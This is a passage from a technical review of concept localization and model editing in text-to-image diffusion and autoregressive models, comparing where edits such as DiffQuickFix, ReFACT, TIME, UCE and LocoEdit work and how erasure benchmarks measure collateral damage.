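Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SplitFlux*, repeated the prompt experiment behind B-LoRA in FLUX. They ran two prompts separately and used the text vectors from each block of those runs in a third run. One set of prompts changed the object and another changed its colour, with 100 pictures for each set. Counting blocks from zero, the results were:

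| Blocks that received the second prompt | Object changed | Colour changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–18 | 0% | 0% |
| 19–56 | 100% | 100% |
| 19–28 | 100% | 0% |
| 29–56 | 0% | 95% |

In the first test, the second prompt's vectors cannot have continued past block 18, because otherwise the later blocks would have drawn the new object. Objects and colours separate even more cleanly than in Stable Diffusion XL, so that part of the U-Net findings seems to hold. Yang and colleagues call the last 28 blocks style blocks, but this test used only colour words, so it provides little evidence about brushwork.

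Other experiments found that the early blocks matter a great deal. In *TexTailor*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations to test Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Qwen-Image one block at a time. They removed the block, set its text vectors to zero, or doubled them. Removing blocks 0 to 5 or the last few blocks did the most damage, as did removing block 18 in FLUX. Setting the text vectors to zero usually did more damage than removing the whole block, especially in FLUX's dual-stream half. This may be because zeroed vectors pass down the network and deprive every later block of the prompt, whereas removing a block leaves the text vectors intact for the next one.

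Block 18, the last dual-stream block, stands out in two more studies. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) used activation size and activation patching to choose it as the most influential block for attributes such as age and hair curliness. The steering experiments then changed every block from 18 onward, so they do not test block 18 alone. An earlier method, Stable Flow, bypassed single blocks and measured how much the picture changed. According to *DiFuse* (2026), it identified ten vital blocks in FLUX.1 dev: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56.

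These results can all be right. Bypassing block 18 removes everything it does to the image, including processing that every picture needs. Yang and colleagues changed only the words that block 18 and the earlier blocks received, and gave the original words to the 38 blocks after it. The dual-stream blocks may be essential for making any picture, even though the single-stream blocks can change a dog into a cat.

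For the same reason, removing all the text cannot easily separate one attribute from another. Li and colleagues zeroed the text, which removes the words for colour, shape and spatial relations all at once, and found that the three attributes responded in much the same way at each block. The apparent conflict with the separation in *SplitFlux* may therefore come from the method.

### Choosing layers by zeroing keys and values

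*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* searches for layers by zeroing keys and values, and this search also has this weakness. It ranks layers by their effect on ordinary captions, so the method uses the same three layers (18–20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1–3 in FLUX) for Van Gogh, cubism and every object.

The paper's editing results suggest how poorly such layers fit a particular style. The researchers applied LocoEdit at these layers and had a vision-language model classify the pictures. They also tested two sizes of Infinity, an autoregressive model whose text vectors stay fixed, so LocoEdit's original search for each concept's layers should work there. The table compares how often the classifier failed to find the target before and after the edit. The first figure in each pair comes from the accuracy that the paper reports for unedited pictures:

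| Model | Style not found, before → after | Object not found, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 37.9% → 41.5% | 5.7% → 37.9% |
| FLUX | 68.2% → 66.5% | 4.7% → 35.8% |
| Infinity-2B | 61.2% → 81.3% | 4.4% → 85.7% |
| Infinity-8B | 36.8% → 80.1% | 3.6% → 88.7% |

In FLUX, the classifier missed the style in 66.5% of edited pictures, but it missed the style even more often in unedited ones, so this score doesn't show that the edit worked. The edit worked far better in Infinity, which could be due to the choice of layers or to the different architecture. UCE, which edits all the cross-attention layers, also failed to remove styles from FLUX (67.4%). It removed objects in 87.5% of pictures, though, so for objects, at least, editing only layers 1–3 was not enough.

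### Layers, scales and positions in autoregressive models

An autoregressive model generates a picture in parts, each of which depends on the parts before it. Infinity starts with a very coarse grid and adds finer and finer grids of corrections, ten in all for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. If $r_s$ is the grid at scale $s$ and $y$ is the prompt, the probability of the whole picture is

$$p(r\mid y)=\prod_{s=1}^{S}p(r_s\mid r_1,\dots,r_{s-1},y).$$

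The model predicts all positions in one grid at once. Scales therefore play a role similar to denoising steps, as the model generates the overall structure first and details later.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, locate a concept by layer, scale and position together. At layer $\ell$, scale $s$ and position $p$, they add up what each head reads from the concept's tokens $I$, join the results for all $H$ heads, and take the length:

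$$\text{score}_{\ell,s,p}=\Bigl\lVert\Bigl[\sum_{j\in I}a^{1}_{p,j}v^{1}_{j};\;\dots;\;\sum_{j\in I}a^{H}_{p,j}v^{H}_{j}\Bigr]\Bigr\rVert_2$$

This score leaves out the output matrix $W_O$, which the formula from Zarei and colleagues includes. It measures how much the heads read from the words, so a site can score highly even if the heads' updates to the image largely cancel out.

They average the scores over a concept's prompts and select the top 5% of sites. They can then give those sites the text vectors of a neutral prompt, as in the U-Net experiments, or train only at those sites. Their prompt collection covers 1,467 concepts in ten categories, including brands and weapons. For 500 prompts, they compared the selected sites in Infinity with two controls:

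| Sites changed | CLIP-Score for the concept | CLIP-Score for the background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-ranked 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-ranked 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

These controls make the evidence stronger than that from PixArt-α. The selected sites lowered the concept's score by 0.099, three times as much as random ones, without changing the background. A search of every combination of layer and scale lowered the score only slightly further, to 0.182.

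The damage to the background from the random sites is puzzling, since a neutral prompt describes the same background as the original. The scores may come from training instead of swapping, because the paper gives the same 0.185 in its discussion of fine-tuning, and training at badly chosen sites could easily damage a picture. In a separate test on removing nudity, swapping raised FID, which measures how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 29.3 to 52.4 on ordinary captions, while training at the selected sites raised it only to 29.9.

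The random control also differs from the selected sites in scale. Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7% of the concept signal they target lies in the first two scales. Fine grids have many more positions than coarse ones, so randomly selected sites fall mostly on the fine grids, when the image's main features are probably already set. Choosing random sites from the first two scales would be a stricter control and would test whether layer and position matter as well as timing.

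Jiang and colleagues measured the overlap between two selections as the number of shared sites divided by the number in either selection. For Van Gogh, Batman, nudity and the Eiffel Tower, the overlap averaged 90% between seeds and 84% between prompts for the same concept, but only 4% between different concepts. Two random selections of 5% of the sites would overlap by about 2.6%, so different concepts share hardly more sites than expected by chance, which is surprising because SANA used mostly the same blocks for different concepts. The high overlap within a concept is also surprising for sites that include a position, since Batman can appear anywhere in the picture. If the sites are stable because the main subject is usually in the middle, Batman and the Eiffel Tower should share many of them.

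The unedited model produced 211 detections of nudity on a standard set of risky prompts. Training only the sites selected by scale left 159, by layer 96, by layer and scale 87, and by layer, scale and position 75. Training the whole model left 82. Most of the reduction therefore came from choosing the layers, as in the U-Net experiments, and adding positions made a fairly small difference.

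## Whether editing the located layers works better than editing others

In Infinity, training only the located sites removed slightly more nudity than training the whole model. Many editing methods for diffusion models compute new weights from a formula instead of training, so researchers can try the same edit in several places with little compute. These comparisons give mixed results. One method works in only one of the text encoder's 12 self-attention layers, while another works in nearly every layer where it has been tried.

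### Deriving the edit

Suppose that a weight matrix $W'$ receives a vector $k$ for "Van Gogh", and an editor wants it to give the output $v$ that it normally gives for a neutral phrase. DiffQuickFix, the method that Basu and colleagues built on their tracing results, looks for a new matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wk_i-v_i\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W-W'\rVert^2 .$$

The first term measures how far the new outputs are from their targets over $N$ pairs of prompts. The second is a penalty for leaving the old weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

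$$\sum_i (Wk_i-v_i)k_i^{\top}+\lambda(W-W')=0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $W$ gives the closed-form edit:

$$W=\Bigl(\lambda W'+\sum_i v_ik_i^{\top}\Bigr)\Bigl(\lambda I+\sum_i k_ik_i^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}$$

With a single pair, this simplifies to

$$W=W'+\frac{(v-W'k)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda+\lVert k\rVert^2}.$$

For example, let the old matrix be the identity, so that every input comes out unchanged, and let the edit send the key $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$:

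| Input | Old output | Output with $\lambda=1$ | Output with $\lambda=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.09, 0.91) |
| (0, 1), perpendicular to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8), overlapping with it | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.3, 1.1) | (0.05, 1.35) |

A smaller penalty brings the output for the edited key $k$ closer to its target, but it also shifts the output for the overlapping input further. The output for any input $x$ changes in proportion to $k\cdot x$. If the vector for Monet overlaps with the vector for Van Gogh, an edit to Van Gogh also changes the output for Monet. The editor can limit this change by adding a pair that maps Monet's vector to its old output.

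The derivation of the editing formula works only for a matrix whose output is a linear function of its input. Basu and colleagues (2024) give this as one reason not to edit the U-Net layers that tracing had found, since those layers contain nonlinear steps.

### Where each method makes its edit

DiffQuickFix edits the first self-attention layer of CLIP's text encoder. It rewrites the output matrix, which turns the combined result of the attention heads into an update to each token, and leaves the query, key and value matrices unchanged. The vectors $k$ and $v$ come from the last subject token of the original and replacement prompts, respectively. The edit takes less than a second.

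Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023), in *ReFACT*, edited an MLP layer of the same text encoder, in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They treat the second matrix of the MLP as a memory that returns a value for each key, as Meng and colleagues did in GPT. For the key $k_*$, they average the last subject token's vector over several prompts. To find the value $v_*$, they use gradient descent to search for an output that brings the final end-of-sequence vector of "The President of the United States" close to that of "Joe Biden". The search also pushes it away from the vectors of other texts, including "Donald Trump". This takes up to two minutes, and the edit then follows from a formula:

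$$W=W'+\frac{(v_*-W'k_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

This sends $k_*$ exactly to $v_*$. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions are common among the layer's keys. It reduces the edit's effect on other keys that overlap with $k_*$ in those directions. For example, suppose the first coordinate is common to most keys, and $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1. If the edited key is $(1,1)$ and another concept's key is $(1,0)$, the other concept undergoes half of the edited key's change without $C$, and a tenth with it.

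The remaining methods edit $W_K$ and $W_V$ in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. TIME, an earlier method by Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, changes them in every layer. According to Arad and colleagues, it replaces an unstated assumption with a stated one, for example by making "a pack of roses" behave like "a pack of blue roses". UCE also edits every layer. LocoEdit applies the least-squares formula only to the layers that LocoGen finds with its prompt swap.

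| Method | Weights it changes | How it chooses the layers |
|---|---|---|
| DiffQuickFix | Output matrix of one self-attention layer in the text encoder | Causal tracing |
| ReFACT | Second matrix of one MLP in the text encoder | Trying each layer on validation prompts |
| TIME and UCE | $W_K$ and $W_V$ in all cross-attention layers | No selection |
| LocoEdit | $W_K$ and $W_V$ in a few cross-attention layers | Prompt swapping |

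ReFACT changes 0.24% of the model's parameters, compared with 1.95% for TIME. LocoEdit changes two cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, three in version 2.1, and three to five in XL.

For objects in XL, the full LocoGen paper puts the window at layers 15 to 19, although the conference poster's example starts at layer 45. The paper lists the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the order they run, with the middle block between the two halves. If it numbers XL's layers the same way, the object window falls within the block that Wang and colleagues linked to layout and Frenkel and colleagues linked to content. That would remove most of the disagreement between LocoGen and B-LoRA about where XL controls content.

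### Moving the DiffQuickFix edit to other layers

DiffQuickFix is the clearest case where the located layer matters. Basu and colleagues applied the edit to each of the text encoder's 12 self-attention layers, numbered 0 to 11, and averaged the results over objects, styles and facts. The CLIP-Score for the old concept fell when they edited layer 0, the located layer. It stayed high when they edited any of the other 11, and the pictures looked much like those from the unedited model. They did not try the MLP layers.

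The edit at layer 0 works on a range of concepts. For facts such as who is president, the score for the outdated answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the correct one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Removing 50 artists' styles at once lowered the average score for their names from 0.29 to 0.21. The edit also worked on misspellings such as "van gog" and descriptions such as "Dutch artist with one ear". But "Starry night painting" still produced Van Gogh's style, and the Eiffel Tower still appeared in scenes of Paris after an edit had replaced it with the Taj Mahal. The edit therefore changed the model's response to certain names and descriptions, but the U-Net could still draw what they referred to.

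The failure at layers 1 to 11 adds only limited support to the tracing result because the two experiments are very similar. Both change a single layer's output at the last subject token and test whether that is enough to change the image. Noise can't be the only explanation, since the edit uses ordinary prompts. But an earlier change may still work better because it happens before later tokens have repeatedly read the name.

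The strength of the edit may also differ between layers. The formula moves the edited key a fraction $\lVert k\rVert^2/(\lambda+\lVert k\rVert^2)$ of the way to its target. With $\lambda=1$, a key of length 3 moves 90% of the way, but a key of length 0.5 moves 20%. If Basu and colleagues used the same $\lambda$ in every layer and the keys are shorter in later layers, the edits there were weaker.

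### ReFACT's success in almost every layer

ReFACT's results are hard to reconcile with a single editable site. To choose a layer, Arad and colleagues tried the MLP in each of layers 0 to 10 on validation prompts. They measured efficacy (how often the edit works on its own prompt), generalization (how often it works on related prompts) and specificity (how often other concepts stay as they were). They used two sets of edits, the TIME dataset of unstated assumptions and RoAD, which covers roles and the appearance of objects. Some of the results were:

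| Edited layer | TIME: efficacy | TIME: generalization | TIME: specificity | RoAD: efficacy | RoAD: generalization | RoAD: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.925 | 0.683 | 0.884 | 1.000 | 0.858 | 0.935 |
| 5 | 0.930 | 0.708 | 0.892 | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.927 |
| 7 | 0.940 | 0.717 | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.940 |
| 9 | 0.945 | 0.771 | 0.866 | 1.000 | 0.919 | 0.952 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.801 | 0.832 | 0.996 | 0.906 | 0.962 |

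They chose layer 9 for the TIME dataset and layer 7 for RoAD, both far from the layer that tracing had found. But the choice made little difference to efficacy, which was at least 0.91 in all 11 layers on both datasets. Generalization varied more across layers, although RoAD's validation set has only ten edits, so one or two of them could determine which layer looks best.

Tracing and ReFACT can both be right because they use different replacement values. DiffQuickFix gives a layer the output it would normally have for the replacement prompt. ReFACT searches for an output that produces the desired final end-of-sequence vector, so at layer 9 it can compensate for how earlier layers have processed the name. The first self-attention layer may therefore be the only self-attention layer where an ordinary output is enough, even though an optimized output can override the old concept in many places.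 ReFACT also edits MLPs, which might be easier to edit for some other reason. Searching for optimized outputs in self-attention layers 1 to 11 would distinguish between these two explanations.

The best layer to edit can also depend on the attribute. When Arad and colleagues edited doctors' facial expressions to show emotions such as anger or surprise, editing the lower layers had more effect than editing the higher ones. For most other edits, they found that higher layers generally worked better.

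How an edit changes the weights can matter more than which layer it changes. Arad and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the second matrix of one MLP, in layer 9, which they chose after a search. They trained the model to draw the Tower of Pisa as the Eiffel Tower. The model then drew a tower but no couple for the prompt "A couple in front of the Tower of Pisa", and it drew the Eiffel Tower even for "The Statue of Liberty". ReFACT changed the same kind of matrix without these side effects.

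### Text encoder or cross-attention

On its test sets, ReFACT did better than TIME's edit of all the cross-attention layers:

| Test set and method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME dataset, TIME | 83.2% | 64.1% | 76.0% |
| TIME dataset, ReFACT | 98.2% | 88.0% | 79.2% |
| RoAD, TIME | 52.2% | 42.7% | 75.4% |
| RoAD, ReFACT | 93.4% | 86.8% | 95.4% |

The RoAD comparison puts TIME at a disadvantage because TIME needs the original and replacement prompts to share words. "Apple" and "avocado" share none, so Arad and colleagues applied TIME only to the padding tokens for such edits. They also tried making TIME more like ReFACT, by editing only the end-of-sequence token or by aiming directly at the target prompt. Neither change helped, and they conclude that the difference comes from which component each method edits. However, none of these variants gave TIME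 an optimized value like ReFACT's $v_*$, so the difference could still come from how the methods choose their targets.

For faces, editing the cross-attention layers (TIME) worked better than editing the text encoder (ReFACT). When Arad and colleagues used ReFACT to add glasses to a celebrity, the edit could turn the face into someone else's, while TIME preserved the features better. Moving ReFACT's edit to another layer of the text encoder helped little or not at all. ReFACT may lose details of the person's identity because it pushes the end-of-sequence vector, which summarizes the whole prompt, toward the vector of another text.

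### LocoEdit against edits elsewhere

LocoEdit approximates the swap used in the test that found its layers. After the edit, layers 8 and 9 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 respond to the vector for "Gogh" roughly as they used to respond to the vector for "painting". If the swap removes the style, the edit has a good chance of removing it too.

The swap replaces the whole prompt in those layers, including the end-of-sequence vectors that carry most of its content, whereas LocoEdit computes its edit from the last subject token alone. LocoEdit's edit may still work because the end-of-sequence vectors overlap with the vector for "Gogh", so the edit shifts their keys and values too. If so, the same overlap that causes unwanted changes to Monet would also help remove Van Gogh.

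Basu and colleagues report that LocoEdit removed styles, changed objects and updated facts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL and in OpenJourney. For style, CLIP-Score fell less in version 2.1 and XL than in the other two. LocoGen's swap was less convincing for style than for facts. In its human study, any rating above 1 on a 1-to-5 scale counted as confirming the change. Participants gave a 4 or 5 in 87% of cases for facts, 62% for objects and 38% for styles. Because LocoEdit imitates the swap, its edits would probably leave traces of many styles too.

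The direct comparison between editing LocoGen's layers and editing all cross-attention layers consists of example pictures, which cover objects and facts but not style. In some of them, editing all layers gave the wrong result. Basu and colleagues conclude that the local edit is better, but they chose $\lambda=0.01$ because it gave the best results with LocoEdit, and an edit to all 16 layers may need a larger penalty. They also did not edit two arbitrary layers, so the examples can't show whether LocoGen's choice of layers matters or whether changing fewer layers is enough to avoid damage. This control matters because steering random layers succeeded about half the time in Zaleska and colleagues' experiment.

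LocoEdit, which edits the U-Net, also scores similarly to DiffQuickFix, which edits the text encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two methods were comparable for style, LocoEdit was better for facts, and DiffQuickFix lowered the score more for objects. On 320 ordinary prompts, the average CLIP-Score (multiplied by 100) was 30.04 before editing. After a style edit, it was 29.99 with LocoEdit and 29.61 with DiffQuickFix. After an object edit, it was 29.40 and 29.32, respectively. Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore has at least two good places to edit style, one in each network.

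### DeepFloyd, where finding the layers was not enough

In DeepFloyd, LocoEdit failed when it edited the layers that LocoGen had found, and the resulting pictures made no sense. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the T5 text encoder, where information about Van Gogh can be in tokens other than "Gogh". Changing the response to the last subject token alone is therefore not enough, and they suspect that changing the response to every token would lose too much other information. Kaplan and colleagues found that the decisive token can be anywhere in an object's name, which supports the claim that the information is not always in the last token.

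But if the edit had only missed some tokens, the model should still have drawn recognizable Van Goghs. The pictures were meaningless, which suggests that the edit also damaged the response to other words. This would happen if T5's token vectors overlapped strongly, because the formula changes each input in proportion to its overlap with the edited key. Measuring these overlaps in T5 and CLIP would test this explanation.

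### Layer-by-layer tests in language models

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested, fact by fact, whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect of the MLPs around each of nine layers. They also edited each layer separately with ROME, the method by Meng and colleagues on which ReFACT's formula is modeled. Each edit was meant to replace the true answer with a false one, and they scored it by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved.

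If facts are easiest to edit where tracing finds them, a larger tracing effect should go with a higher editing score. Hase and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. When they used regression to predict the editing scores, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

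The edits scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Much of the variation explained by the choice of layer therefore probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the others. Such high scores also leave little variation for tracing to predict. However, the result held when Hase and colleagues used other measures of success, another dataset, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods. Tracing was slightly more useful when the edit resembled the tracing experiment, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's name, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

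They suggest that many layers could store a fact, though only some do, and that an edit in one layer can override what others contribute. ReFACT edits were highly effective at every layer tested, which fits this explanation well. Tracing shows where information about a fact is present during a run, but that may not be the best place to edit the fact.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied tracing and editing in models that generate text, not images, by gradually filling in masked tokens. They edited four neighboring layers at a time, moving through each model, and compared editing success with the tracing effects for the same layers. In LLaDA, the two measures ranked the layers almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement. In Dream, the rankings matched less well because editing success did not decline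 along with tracing effects after the early and middle layers.

The result for LLaDA does not contradict that of Hase and colleagues. Park and Jo compared averages over many facts and used different facts for tracing and editing. If most facts trace to layer 6, and layer 6 is also the best place to edit on average, the averages will agree even if a fact that traces to layer 20 is still easiest to edit at layer 6. A high correlation is also weaker evidence here than it would be for independent layers, because neighbouring four-layer windows share three layers and their scores therefore change smoothly.

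Park and Jo also found that an edit in a good layer can fail because of how they chose its target value. LLaDA gave new four-token answers only 27% of the time after editing. They had optimized the edit for a fully masked answer, but the model fills in the answer over several steps, so it also processes partly completed versions. Including these versions in the optimization raised the success rate to 73% without changing which layers were edited.

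### A layer-by-layer test for image models

The experiments with DiffQuickFix, ReFACT and LocoEdit only partly test whether editing the located layers works better than editing others. For DiffQuickFix, Basu and colleagues compared tracing with editing across the text encoder's self-attention layers, but reported only averages over concepts. For ReFACT, Arad and colleagues edited almost every MLP layer without tracing any of them. LocoEdit's local edits are compared with edits to all layers only in example pictures. None of these experiments shows whether a concept that depends on unusual layers is easier to edit in those layers.

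To find out, an experimenter could apply the design of Hase and colleagues to the 16 cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They would choose, say, 100 artists, objects and people that the model draws reliably. For each concept $c$ and layer $\ell$, they would measure the effect $t_{c,\ell}$ of swapping the prompt at that layer. They would then edit the same layer in a fresh copy of the model and measure the edit's success $s_{c,\ell}$ on prompts not used for the swap. A regression could separate the possible reasons for success:

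$$s_{c,\ell}=a_c+b_\ell+\beta\,t_{c,\ell}+\text{error}$$

Here $a_c$ reflects how easy the concept is to edit at any layer, and $b_\ell$ reflects how well the layer works across concepts. If $\beta$ is clearly positive, locating each concept separately helps. If only $b_\ell$ matters, one search per model is enough to find layers that can be used for every concept.

The edits should also do equal damage to unrelated pictures. All cross-attention layers receive the same token vectors, so the same $\lambda$ moves each layer the same fraction of the way to its target, but that movement may damage unrelated pictures far more in some layers than in others. The experimenter could use a separate set of concepts to choose a $\lambda$ for each layer, so that unrelated pictures change by the same amount whichever layer is edited. This would also help avoid the ceiling in Hase and colleagues' results,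 where edits worked almost everywhere.

Testing single layers would miss pairs that matter only together, so the experiment should also compare LocoGen's two-layer windows with random pairs and with all 16 layers. CLIP-Score shouldn't measure both the swap and the edit, because an error in how CLIP recognizes a particular artist would affect both scores and make them seem related. Tracing could be a second predictor in the same regression, but the swap should better predict how well an edit works, because a cross-attention edit resembles the swap so closely. If it didn't, that would be strong evidence against using localization to choose where to edit.

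With 20 pictures per concept and layer, the single-layer swaps and edits would require 64,000 pictures, not many more than the roughly 50,000 that Arad and colleagues generated to evaluate ReFACT.

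## Measuring what an edit changes and what it damages

An edit that removes Van Gogh's style should stop the model from imitating him however the prompt describes him, and should leave everything else alone. No single set of prompts can test all of this, so researchers use several:

| What they test | Example prompt | What the edited model should draw |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | A house in the style of Van Gogh | An ordinary painted house |
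| Generalization | A house by the painter of *The Starry Night* | An ordinary painted house |
| Specificity for nearby concepts | A house in the style of Monet | A house that looks like a Monet |
| Specificity for unrelated prompts | A photo of a dog on a sofa | A dog on a sofa, as before |
| Overall quality | Thousands of ordinary captions | Pictures as realistic as before |

To score many pictures, researchers often use CLIP as a classifier with two choices. They compare each picture $I_i$ with a text that contains the old concept and with a text that contains its replacement. Efficacy is the share of the $n$ pictures that fit the new text better:

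$$\text{efficacy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\cos(E_{I_i},E_{\text{new}})>\cos(E_{I_i},E_{\text{old}})\bigr]$$

A picture counts as a success if CLIP scores it higher with "a painting of a house" than with "a house in the style of Van Gogh". A picture of a plain house that scores 0.27 and 0.24 passes, but so does a grey blur that scores 0.16 and 0.15, because CLIP has to choose one of the two texts. Generalization is the share of successes on reworded prompts. Specificity is the share of pictures from other prompts, such as the one about Monet, that still fit their own prompt better.

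### The test sets for TIME and ReFACT

*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) introduced the editing method TIME and a set of 147 edits called TIMED. One edit makes dogs green. After it, five positive prompts, such as "a puppy" and "a bulldog", should produce green dogs, and five negative prompts, such as "a cat" and "a wolf", should not produce green animals. Orgad and colleagues dropped the edits for which unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew poor pictures, leaving 104, and generated 24 pictures per prompt.

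| Model | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10.5% | 12.3% | 90.1% | 12.67 |
| Edited with TIME | 88.1% | 69.0% | 68.3% | 12.10 |
| Unedited, with the new attribute in the prompt | 98.1% | 94.7% | 90.1% | 12.67 |

The last row shows roughly the best result an edit could achieve. TIME's success on an edit correlated with this upper limit (0.73), so a low score can result from the model drawing the new version badly rather than from editing the wrong layers.

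Arad and colleagues built RoAD in the same format, with 100 edits. One edit changes the Prince of Wales from Charles to William. The prompt "heir apparent to the British throne" should then produce William, but "Prince Harry" should still produce Harry. On RoAD, ReFACT's specificity is 95.4%, close to the unedited model's 99.4%.

TIME had almost the same specificity on RoAD as on TIMED, but its FID was 17.56 on RoAD, and some pictures were no longer coherent. The negative prompts can easily fail to reveal such damage, because CLIP is only used to classify whether a picture looks more like Harry or William.

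The judge also affects the scores. When Arad and colleagues tested TIME on TIMED with a different version of CLIP as the judge, they measured 83.2% efficacy instead of 88.1%, and 76.0% specificity instead of 68.3%. The unedited model's specificity was also higher, at 95.7%. Both papers report the same FID for TIME, so the edited models were probably the same, and most of the difference probably came from the judge.

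### What happens to Monet

Neither test set is designed for painters' styles, but three broader benchmarks cover them.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UnlearnCanvas*, took 400 photographs of 20 kinds of object and used commercial software to render each in 60 styles. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the resulting 24,000 pictures and trained a classifier to recognize both the style and the object. After erasing a style or an object with one of nine methods, they ran the classifier on the edited model's images and counted how often it still recognized the erased concept, other concepts of the same type (style or object), and concepts of the other type.

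In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 33 targets, ten of them artists' styles. A language model wrote most of the 16,000 prompts per target. They also checked whether the edited model could still draw nearby concepts, which they chose by taking the 100 dictionary words closest to the target in CLIP.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, which groups over 100 concepts by how they are related. After erasing Van Gogh, for example, the researchers tested the model on similar painters such as Cézanne and Émile Bernard. They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

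All three benchmarks include ESD, which fine-tunes the U-Net, and UCE, the closed-form edit to every cross-attention layer. These are their results for styles:

| Benchmark and measure | Unedited | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnCanvas: erased style recognized | about 98% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| UnlearnCanvas: other styles recognized | about 98% | 81.0% | 60.2% |
| Holistic Unlearning Benchmark: erased style present | 63.8% | 9.8% | 36.3% |
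| Holistic Unlearning Benchmark: nearby concepts present | 69.8% | 38.4% | 69.6% |
| EraseBench: erased artist recognized | 72.3% | 15.1% | 21.1% |
| EraseBench: similar artists recognized | 69.0% | 40.3% | 61.0% |

UCE harms other styles more than ESD does in UnlearnCanvas, but it harms nearby concepts much less than ESD does in the other two benchmarks. One likely reason is that UnlearnCanvas tests styles the model has just learned through fine-tuning rather than in its original training. UCE's edit may also have been too strong for the fine-tuned model, since its FID there was 182, the worst of the nine methods.

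ESD and UCE are both less effective when the prompt paraphrases the erased artist's name. In EraseBench, CLIP recognized the artist in 15.1% of ESD's pictures when the prompt used the name, but in 61.9% when it used a paraphrase. For UCE, the figures were 21.1% and 52.2%.

Narrower targets are even harder. Zhang and colleagues also tried to erase combinations of a style and an object, such as dogs in Van Gogh's style. ESD removed the combination in 91% of cases, but the model then produced other objects in the same style only 5% of the time, and the same object in other styles only 15%. Repeated edits can also do sudden damage. When Zhang and colleagues erased six styles one after another with UCE, average accuracy on everything else fell from 81% to 29% after the second edit.

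### Look-alikes and subordinate concepts

An edit can also damage things that merely look like the target. Amara and colleagues found that models edited to remove koalas had trouble with tree kangaroos. Moon and colleagues erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, and then asked for a photo of a banana. The unedited model drew a banana in eight of ten pictures, but the model edited with ESD drew one in two of ten.

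Conversely, a broad edit can miss concepts it should include. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, using $79\times4^3=5{,}056$ prompts. Each prompt named one of 79 objects, optionally with a size, a colour and a material, each chosen from three options. After a broad class such as "vehicle" was removed, members such as cars still appeared in more than 80% of cases in six categories. An edit that removes "Impressionism" might similarly leave Monet's style intact.

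In version 1.4, CLIP's accuracy on concepts that the edits should have preserved fell from 92% to between 53% and 67%, with larger drops for concepts closer to the target. Attributes also moved to the wrong object. For instance, after an edit removed "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant.

The choice of replacement also affects the damage. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) mapped each erased concept to seven alternatives, including a synonym, related and unrelated concepts, and an empty prompt. A closely related replacement preserved other concepts best. Experimenters comparing two layers should therefore use the same replacement in both. Otherwise, one layer might seem safer to edit only because replacing Van Gogh with "a painting" does less damage than replacing him with an empty prompt.

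Benchmarks from 2026 address some of the remaining gaps. *Mosaic* (2026) tests removing several concepts from the same picture. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026), whose targets include Van Gogh, adds a measure of how removing one concept affects related ones, such as how removing guns affects cameras. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, put twelve methods and nine measures into one program. They report that inconsistent evaluation had hidden large trade-offs between removal and image quality.

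In November 2026, Li and colleagues tested whether erasure preserved the styles of Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Munch and Warhol. They kept a prompt only if Stable Diffusion 1.4 showed its concept in all five trial pictures, so if a style is missing after an edit, the cause is unlikely to be a failure of the original model. This check is weaker for their tests on Stable Diffusion 3, which may respond to those prompts differently.

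### Whether editing fewer layers does less damage

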